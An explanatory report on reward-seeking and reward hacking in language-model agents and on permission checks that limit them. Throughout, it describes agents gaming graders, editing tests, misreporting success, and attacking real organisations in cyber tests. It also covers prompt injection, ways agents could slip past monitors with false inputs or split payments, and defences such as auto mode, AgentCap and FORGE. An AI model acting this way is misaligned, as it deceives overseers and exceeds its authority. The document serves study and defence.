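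A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other's claimed the reverse. Both copies were given the same task. If they behave differently, the model's beliefs about the grader must influence its behaviour. The paper calls this influence reward-seeking.

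They applied the method to o3 at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking the promise. Late in training, it broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if they said that it rewards honesty. At an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

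To test whether the model simply came to believe invented documents more readily during training, Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents about conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and developers over how to format code. The influence of those documents changed comparatively little during training, while the model increasingly sided with the grader. A general increase in gullibility is therefore unlikely to explain the shift toward the grader.

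In these experiments, the prompt did not simply state the grader's preference, because a capable model may take such a statement for a test. GPT-5.5 did this in one example and chose the users' style. Reading a model's reasoning is also not enough to detect when it is aiming at the grader. In another set of tests, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39–42%.

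These results bear on Turner's argument that training need not produce an agent that pursues reward. In this training run, the model's choices came to depend more on what it believed the grader would reward. This does not show that the model wanted reward for its own sake, which the definition deliberately leaves open. The experiment covers only one training run, and the released o3 received safety training afterwards. The model did not interfere with its grader in the promise task, but a model that chooses actions by their expected score has a reason to falsify that score if it can, as the causal diagrams predict.

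Training a model to cheat made it follow the grader more. The two sets of documents shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by an average of 33 percentage points. The average was 86 points in versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

### How a rare habit can spread

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever occurs in successful attempts, including habits that did not cause the success. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at various tasks and 50 succeed. It speculates about the grader in 20 of the successful attempts and in 10 of the others, or 30% overall. If training made its next attempts resemble only the successful ones, it would speculate in 40% of them. This follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which selection changes a trait's average by the covariance between the trait and success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*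 (2026) tests the equation on a simple simulated learner. A trait that had no effect on reward but tended to accompany good actions became more common. A trait that never appeared at the start could not spread.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to predict what training will amplify. If a behaviour occurs in a share π of attempts and earns *g* more reward than the alternative, the logarithm of its odds, *L*, grows at the rate

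d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2κη*g*π(1 − π),

where κη is a constant of the training method. One factor of π appears because training can reinforce a behaviour only when it occurs, and 1 − π because a behaviour that nearly always occurs has little left to displace. At a share of 1%, the log-odds grow about 25 times more slowly than at 50%. If *g* stays the same, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% needs about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. A related equation for total reward, which the developers had fitted to a single run, predicted the gains in 318 runs fairly well (a correlation of 0.79).

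The results from Countdown-Code are consistent with this. In a further test, Khalifa and colleagues held the number of practice examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating. Models given a 5% share began to cheat later than those given 10% or 20%.

The same reasoning suggests that training on more varied tasks, with the same amount of computing, could favour strategies that work on all of them, including reward-seeking. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 rounds of training evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in 100 rounds if there are ten kinds, but in only ten rounds if there are 100 kinds. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 1,000 rounds in both cases.

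*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to predict that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first. But real training may reward honest general strategies, such as reading instructions carefully, just as widely. Developers often add variety to stop models from learning narrow tricks, so it matters whether the prediction holds for large models.

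### Remedies with data

Thaman tested a hardened version of the benchmark in which the agent could not write to the evaluation files and could read fewer files overall. The grader also checked each step and rejected results in the wrong format, and some intermediate values were random. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance. Strict formats and locked files reduced exploits by 41.5% when used alone, and restricting what the agent could read reduced them by 36.9%.

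In some cases, an agent that could no longer reach the answers did the work instead. In one task, o3 copied the answers from a folder meant for the grader in two steps, where the honest solution takes about eight. Without the folder, it solved the task honestly. But Gui's models kept searching for an answer that was not there. Isolation reliably limits what an agent can achieve, but it may not change what the agent tries. Gui points out that the same searches on a developer's own computer would reach private files and passwords.

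Making tests read-only protects the grading rule but not the inputs it uses. In Countdown-Code, locking the test file would have stopped the larger model's usual method but not the smaller model's, which was to change the target number in the other file. To prevent that, the grader would have to take the target from its own copy of the problem, as the separate check does. That check finds every false success, much as Xia's independent meters exposed false solar data. It is easy here because it only has to verify a sum, but a grader for a long report or a new drug has no such check.

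Hidden tests are another common defence, because an agent can't edit tests it can't reach or write a program that handles only the cases in them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems: hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a second language model that judges the solution. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection very little.

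Hidden tests may encourage some shortcuts. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploits rose sharply at the fifth step, the first with criteria the agent could not see. Thaman attributes this to the agent having less reason to do its work properly when it can't check it. Longer chains also required more work, but exploits levelled off at six and seven steps, which fits Thaman's explanation better than a steady effect of length.

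Changing the instructions helps less reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, models cheated in 33.0% of runs, mostly by looking for published solutions. When the instructions listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, models cheated in 8.5% of runs. But four models cheated more after a warning, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test equipment, which could replace copying with tampering.

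Rejecting one agent's cheat may not stop other agents from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. An operator who catches a cheat should therefore remove it from the shared record as well as reject it.

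Monitors that read an agent's reasoning catch only some exploits. In Thaman's tests, agents explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually by saying the shortcut was efficient, and gave no justification for the other 28%. For a similar reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds.

### Artificial set-ups and low rates

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, are more cautious about such evidence. They reviewed 19 studies of dangerous behaviour in AI systems and rated whether each one measured what it claimed to and whether its result would carry over to ordinary use. They judged the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", meaning it points towards the behaviour but has serious weaknesses. They note that the two reward-hacking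 studies they reviewed found low rates, and that nobody had confirmed the behaviour under natural conditions. They also suspect that striking results are over-represented, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

The criticism that researchers set up the conditions for tampering fits the older experiments well. Denison and colleagues had to reward their model for a series of lesser offences before it edited its reward code, and then it did so in about one trial in 700. The tomato-watering gridworld included a bucket that made every tomato look watered to the agent. Palisade's chess models faced an opponent they couldn't beat by playing fairly.

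But Uuk and colleagues covered only systems released up to mid-2025, and some newer results show higher rates. In Vaid's experiments, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any others do it. The agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, but nobody had trained them to cheat for the experiment. Closer inspection can also uncover more cheating. According to Kouremetis, an earlier US government audit found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same cybersecurity benchmark. The two audits covered different models, so part of the difference may come from how often the models cheat.

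There is less evidence from ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, none of them designed to tempt the agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, which gives a false input to whoever relies on that approval. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then disabled it. The sessions came from a public collection and from the traffic of Transluce, the organisation that ran the study, so other companies' rates may differ.

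Agents have also made large-scale attempts to tamper with a grader without being asked to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that worked together on ways to fool an automated scorer and studied how to edit or delete transcripts that they wrongly believed the scorer would read.

At the low rate that Denison and colleagues measured, a million trials would still include about 1,400 edits to the reward code. If the edits earned more reward, training the model on those trials would make the edits more common.

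## Permission checks on AI agents and the facts they rely on

Companies let language models run commands, move money and attack test machines, and limit these actions with permission checks. The weakest check is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as an order to attack only simulated targets, because the agent both chooses the action and judges whether it meets the condition.

### A condition that the agent judges

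In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth case in August. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a machine on a fictional network. Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests.

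The models therefore started with a false input, and Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, but it changed its view in a longer assessment in September. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. By then it had seen a lot of evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic separately showed each tool result from the incident to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times.

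Anthropic then tested whether the model's belief affected its actions. Researchers restarted the model just before it committed to the upload and added signs that the target was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

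The model apparently went ahead unless it was nearly certain that the target was real. A safer rule would stop it unless it had good evidence that the target was simulated. Like that rule, Xia's recomputed voltage limit puts the burden of proof on showing that it is safe to proceed.

A similar incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also involved Claude Mythos 5, but it did not begin with a false claim about the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, and that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the institute gave the model internet access on purpose. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*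 reports that the developer refused it.

The institute replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, although the model often answered that an attack would be harmful when asked separately.

A false input and an ignored input need different repairs. If an operator overfills a tank because the gauge reads low, the plant needs a better gauge, but if the operator can see the true level and keeps pumping, it needs an automatic shutoff. In the institute's replay, giving the agent accurate information was not enough. This suggests that the agent ignored the input but does not prove it, because the model may have taken the statement about a real person as part of the test.

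Other models responded better to information. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in one of Anthropic's incidents, went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated copy of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test does not show what they would do on the real internet.

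A written reminder helped Mythos 5 only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of runs when a message restricting it to the named targets was the last thing in its context, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed the message.

OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, so a model in that environment cannot reach a real company, whatever it believes about its targets. This protection depends on the network configuration, which is what failed in Anthropic's tests, so someone has to check from inside the environment that outside connections fail.

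### What a reference monitor leaves out

The reference monitor is a standard design in computer security for a check outside the agent. James Anderson described it in a 1972 study for the US Air Force as a mechanism that allows or denies every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. It must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to verify.

These requirements do not cover whether the facts the monitor consults are true. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE. Its guarantee of policy enforcement holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action ("complete mediation") and receives facts that correctly describe the relevant events and identities ("faithful observation").

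Suppose an online shop lets a language model agent issue refunds of up to $500 per payment, and a manager has to approve anything larger. A few lines of code check each payment, and the agent can't change or bypass them, so the check is a sound reference monitor. A customer who paid $1,200 for a camera asks for a refund.

The check fails if the agent supplies the amount. The agent could request a full refund of a $1,200 order but give the order's value as $480. The code approves the request because $480 is below the $500 limit, and the payment service refunds the full $1,200. To prevent this, the shop can have the check read the order's value from the order database and have the payment service pay exactly the amount the check approved.

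The agent could also split the refund into three payments of $400, each correctly stated and below the limit. To catch this, the check needs the total already refunded, which is recorded in the payment ledger. If the shop applies the limit to the total for each order, the first $400 goes through and the check rejects the second, which would bring the total to $800. The check and the ledger entry have to happen in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both be checked against a total of zero.

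The shop might also allow refunds of up to $5,000 for business customers and let the agent fill in the customer type. The check should instead read the customer type from the customer's account. That works only if the agent cannot edit that field, and support agents can often edit accounts because they update addresses. The shop therefore has to let the agent change the address but not the customer type.

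Some facts can't be checked against a record. Only the customer knows whether the camera arrived broken, so a check can confirm that the customer made the claim but not that it is true. In Palumbo and colleagues' test policies for an airline, approval of a cancellation similarly depends partly on the reason the passenger gives. Their retail policies rely more on the shop's records, for instance to find an order's original payment method.

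### Auto mode reads commands and ignores explanations

Many permission decisions depend on what a user wanted, which isn't stored in any database. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic concluded that people stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, decides instead.

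Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read files and edit those inside the project without a decision from the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions first go through a fast yes-or-no filter. If the filter flags an action, the classifier evaluates it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which contain the exact commands the agent proposes to run. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because it could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example with a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. The agent also writes the commands, but the computer will execute them as written, so they are better evidence of the action than a description would be.

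Anthropic also removes the results of earlier tool calls from the classifier's input. These results can contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file to redirect the agent. The classifier rarely needs them. For example, if the agent tries to send passwords to an unknown website, the classifier can tell from the user's messages that nobody asked for this.

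Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a test of overreaching actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The 2026 incidents give some further support for removing the prose. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic tested it on.

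As a result, the classifier cannot check where the agent got its information. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the running jobs and proposes to cancel job abc123. The classifier has not seen the lookup, so it cannot tell whether the agent found this name or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injections, and has the classifier block actions on targets the agent guessed.

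Provenance also becomes a problem when one agent gives work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as a user message, so a task the first agent invented looks like a request from a person. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the handover, while it is still clear that the agent chose the task itself, and again when the results come back.

In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because there were only 52 of these real actions, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

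In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user's message was accurate and came from the right person, but the classifier inferred broader permission than the user had given.

### Auto mode compared with people

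Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

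The testers rejected only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. If each tester had reviewed the commands auto mode let through, auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so reviewers this inattentive would add almost nothing. However, the testers were working in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files.

Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

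In another test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic dangerous actions for two weeks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. These facts matter because the same command can be routine in a private repository and a leak in a public one. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

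In August, Anthropic also reported that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its three latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when the latest models ran without auto mode, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result.

### Where a value came from

Provenance-based authorization restores some of the context that auto mode discards, without relying on the agent to summarise it. The check records where each value first appeared and uses the record to decide whether the agent may act on that value.

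*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks the source of sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and a transaction record that the agent reads contains an instruction to send money to someone else. The payment tool is permitted and the request has the right form, but AgentCap refuses it because the recipient appears only in untrusted text. It would accept a recipient named in the user's request. An approved call receives a signed permit, which in the banking example lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.

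The agent must also declare a purpose from a fixed list. The model chooses the purpose itself, so the declaration does not prove good intent, but it prevents the agent from using a permit issued for one purpose to serve another.

AgentDojo is a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. With GPT-5.4, AgentCap reduced successful attacks from 33.2% of 949 attempts to none, but it also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, attacks still succeeded 5.1% of the time, partly because of gaps in the policy.

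FORGE checks the whole history of an action. It stores every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph and links each one to any later events it may have influenced. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends, through any chain of links, on both untrusted text and secret data. An agent that has read a vendor's document may still email a summary of it, unless the agent also read a confidential file in between.

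False dependency links make FORGE block more than necessary, and missing links make its checks overlook something that influenced the action. A language model's output may depend on everything in its conversation, so a strict rule soon treats all its later actions as tainted. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks under a policy of this kind. It completed 62.5% under Palumbo and colleagues' policy, which checks whether the user asked for an action and where its target came from, compared with 83.7% when FORGE was off. Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

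The FORGE and AgentCap teams both tested GPT-4o on 949 attacks from the same benchmark, but without any defence the attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time in one study and 25.2% in the other. The set-ups must have differed, so these figures cannot be used to rank FORGE and AgentCap.

Blocking some of an agent's actions can help it complete more tasks. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%. Success there requires following the airline's rules, and an agent that learns why its action was blocked can correct the action. In retail, the rate rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%.

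The shop's refund check would have to treat provenance differently from a check in AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, the check protects the user, so a recipient named by the user is trustworthy. In the shop, the user is the customer, who gains from a larger refund, so an amount in the customer's message should not count as evidence of what the shop owes, even though its provenance is clear.

### Facts that change before the action

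A fact can be true when the agent reads it and false by the time the agent acts. For example, a manager may approve deploying a program, then withdraw the approval while the agent is preparing to deploy it. The program has not changed, so a check of the program alone still passes.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In five cases, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. In the other 12, nothing the approval depended on had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover.

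Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which the system that owns each fact signs it, and the service responsible for the change checks the facts and makes the change in one indivisible step. For the refund, the payment service would confirm the manager's approval, the order and the amount while writing the payment to the ledger. This would prevent two simultaneous refunds from both passing because the total was still zero.

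All the facts must also belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a $900 refund, and the customer then decides to keep some of the goods, which changes the order. A second manager approves a refund for the changed order but then withdraws the approval. If a check tests separately whether a live approval exists and whether the order is current, both tests pass, the first because of the old approval and the second because of the withdrawn one. But there is no valid approval for the current order. Santos-Grueiro's check rejects this combination because each signed fact identifies the approval it belongs to.

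Five language models worked on tasks in which someone withdrew an approval or changed a fact after the model had started. Their instructions allowed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. With no signal that anything had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 trials and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When they received a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one trial and Sonnet 5.5 in none. When they could look up the current status but nothing prompted them to, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always checked and made two unauthorised changes, while Sonnet 5.5 usually did not check and made 22.

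These agents mostly obeyed a true input when it reached them, unlike Mythos 5 in the institute's replay. Their main weakness was that they did not look for changes. A check at the moment of action doesn't depend on the agent looking, and with it in place none of the models made an unauthorised change. That result follows from the experiment's design, which used the same rule to block changes and to score them. Two other results are more informative: the check blocked no legitimate changes in trials where nothing had been altered, and it added less than a millisecond on average in a separate timing test.

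When the approval service and the payment service are separate, the approval service can issue a single-use permit that expires after a short time. If the manager withdraws the approval, the permit may still work until it expires. A short permit may expire before a slow payment is ready, but a longer one leaves more time for a payment that is no longer approved to go through.

### Confirming the result and the check

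Some checks depend on whether the agent has done what it reports. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same. A separate verifier then looks at new screenshots and ignores the agent's report. For instance, an agent asked to move a meeting has not finished until the calendar shows the new time and the flight booking is unchanged.

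TaskVM met all the conditions on 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent without it, and took about 2.2 times as long. The three-task difference could easily be due to chance. The verifier used the same language model as the agent, so both might misread a screen in the same way. A screenshot taken after an irreversible payment cannot stop it, so the refund limit would still need a check beforehand.

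Users of an online agent also cannot see whether its operator runs the advertised safety check. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, run the agent and a publicly available check inside a protected part of a computer. The hardware signs a statement of which program ran, its input and its output. When the researchers altered the check, the signed statement or the agent's answer, verification detected every change. The protected set-up made responses about 34% slower on average.

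The signature proves that the check ran, but the check can still be wrong. In the same study, one of the tested checks missed 46% of unsafe content. In the refund case, the hardware could correctly certify that the $500 rule had run on the number 480, even though the shop was about to pay $1,200.

| System | What the check relies on | Main test result | What can still mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
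| Auto mode (Anthropic) | User messages and commands | Missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones | Unclear consent, unseen tool results |
| AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao) | Where each sensitive argument came from | GPT-5.4: attacks fell from 33.2% to 0% | A wrongly trusted source |
| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | Everything that may have influenced an action | GPT-4o: attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, ordinary tasks from 83.7% to 62.5% | A missing link in the history |
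| Commit-time authorization (Santos-Grueiro) | Facts signed by their owners | No unauthorised changes, by design | A dishonest owner, a fact the policy omits |
| TaskVM (Yang and colleagues) | New screenshots | 21 of 36 tasks, against 18 without it | A misread screen |
| Attested guardrails (Jin and colleagues) | Hardware-signed record of the check | Detected all tampering | A false input or a wrong verdict |

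The AgentCap and FORGE attack tests used text planted by an outsider. An agent that tries to get its action approved without outside prompting, as some models did when they cheated on their graders, might look for gaps in the permission checks that planted text does not test.

### Lost rules, false blocks and wrong records

An agent can lose rules as well as facts when the software around it shortens a long session to fit the limited amount of text a language model can read at a time. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) replayed recorded sessions to test what happens to rules when space runs short. Rules stored with the protected system instructions survived, but rules stored as part of the task sometimes disappeared, turned into weaker summaries or stayed only because the session exceeded its limit. A separate test of behaviour produced no unsafe proposals in 90 trials, so there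 is no evidence yet that losing a rule this way leads to violations. A check outside the agent avoids the problem by keeping its own copy of the rule.

False blocks are harder to avoid. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that accepts a condition such as "tests passed" only after observing an event that establishes it, and that blocks when the risk is unclear. It made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases, but most of those cases called for a block. On one benchmark it blocked 54 of 56 harmless tasks and scored 84.4%, the same as a check that blocked everything would have scored. On another it blocked 15 of 16 harmless tasks and scored 90.8%, below the 92.6% that blocking everything would have scored.

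FAVA did much better with detailed records of what an agent had done, deciding all 190 of these cases correctly, including 76 harmless ones. The difference suggests that the quality of the evidence mattered more than the logic applied to it, although the two kinds of case also differed in other ways.

Users who are interrupted too often turn the check off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed all permission requests or turned them off for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed. These users resemble the German machine operators who bypassed the safety guards on their machines to save time. A check that blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions and lets the agent try another way gives users much less reason to turn it off.

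Reading a fact from its owner does not help if the owner's record is wrong. If a clerk has entered the camera buyer as a business customer, the repaired refund check will approve a $1,200 refund without a manager. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system cannot compensate for a source that the policy wrongly trusts, and Xia's gate made errors in the same way when its phase labels were wrong. The shop could compare the account with a tax registration held by another authority, but that would slow every large refund.

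The shop could also limit its losses without checking any of these facts. If it pays refunds from a separate account and adds $2,000 to it each morning, false amounts, split payments and wrong labels together cannot cost more than the balance, as long as the account cannot be overdrawn and the agent cannot add money to it. But two honest refunds for expensive cameras would also empty the account, and the next customer would have to wait for a manager or until the next day.
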